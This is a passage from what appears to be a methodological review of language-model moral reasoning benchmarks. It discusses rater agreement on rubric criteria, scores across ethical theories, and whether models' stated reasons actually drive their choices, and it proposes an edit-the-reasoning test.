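We also cannot tell from the paper's agreement figure whether two experts would write similar criteria for the same case. Two experts who checked whether models' answers met the criteria agreed well (a kappa of 0.75), but they were using the same criteria. For each case, one expert wrote the list and a second reviewed and edited it, so there were no independently written lists to compare. About 83 per cent of the experts came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, and Handoko and colleagues recommend repeating the work in other cultures.

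A simple check would be to have two experts independently write criteria for the same case, then score the same answers with both lists. If Answer A beat Answer B on one list and lost on the other, the ranking would depend on which expert wrote the criteria. The experts should also assign weights independently, since they can agree that Maya's friendship with Alex matters but give it different weights, such as 1 and 3.

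A separate set of 150 cases has 30 for each of the five theories that Huang and colleagues later used, with criteria based on that theory. The models had to reason according to the theory, and averaged 65.9 per cent for Kant's ethics and 64.8 for utilitarianism, but 58.0 for virtue ethics and 56.7 for contractarianism. A model can be worse at applying a theory without being biased against it, so these scores don't establish the partiality towards the first two that Chiu and colleagues see in them. The criteria for virtue ethics may also have been harder to meet, since each theory had its own cases and criteria.

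### Whether the reasons affect the choice

Like a stage score, a concept score does not show that the reasons in a text influenced the model's decision. Snoswell and colleagues found that none of the 69 papers investigated whether models' justifications were the actual reasons for their verdicts.

The MoralLens study offers a little indirect evidence. How often models saved the larger group correlated more strongly with the reasons they gave before choosing than with the reasons they gave afterwards. Samway and colleagues suggest that reasoning before a choice is the better guide to how a model decides, but acknowledge that they cannot establish causation. Because the correlation is across models, it shows that models that talk more about the number of lives tend to save more lives, but not that the talk changed any particular choice.

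The text a model writes before its answer can also score quite differently from the answer itself. In MoReBench, models' scores for the two had a correlation of only 0.21, or 0.47 after correcting for length, and neither correlation was statistically significant. A good score for one text is therefore weak evidence about the other, and even weaker evidence about the process that produced both.

Researchers could test whether a reason affects a model's choice by editing it. They could stop the model after it has written that Alex might die, replace that sentence with one saying that Alex will recover within the hour, and let the model continue. If the model still recommends turning back because Alex is in danger, the original sentence probably had little effect. If the recommendation changes, the reason did affect the choice, at least in that case.

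Passing this test would not show what the model would do when it could act. Snoswell and colleagues point out that a model's understanding of moral concepts does not predict whether its behaviour conforms to them.
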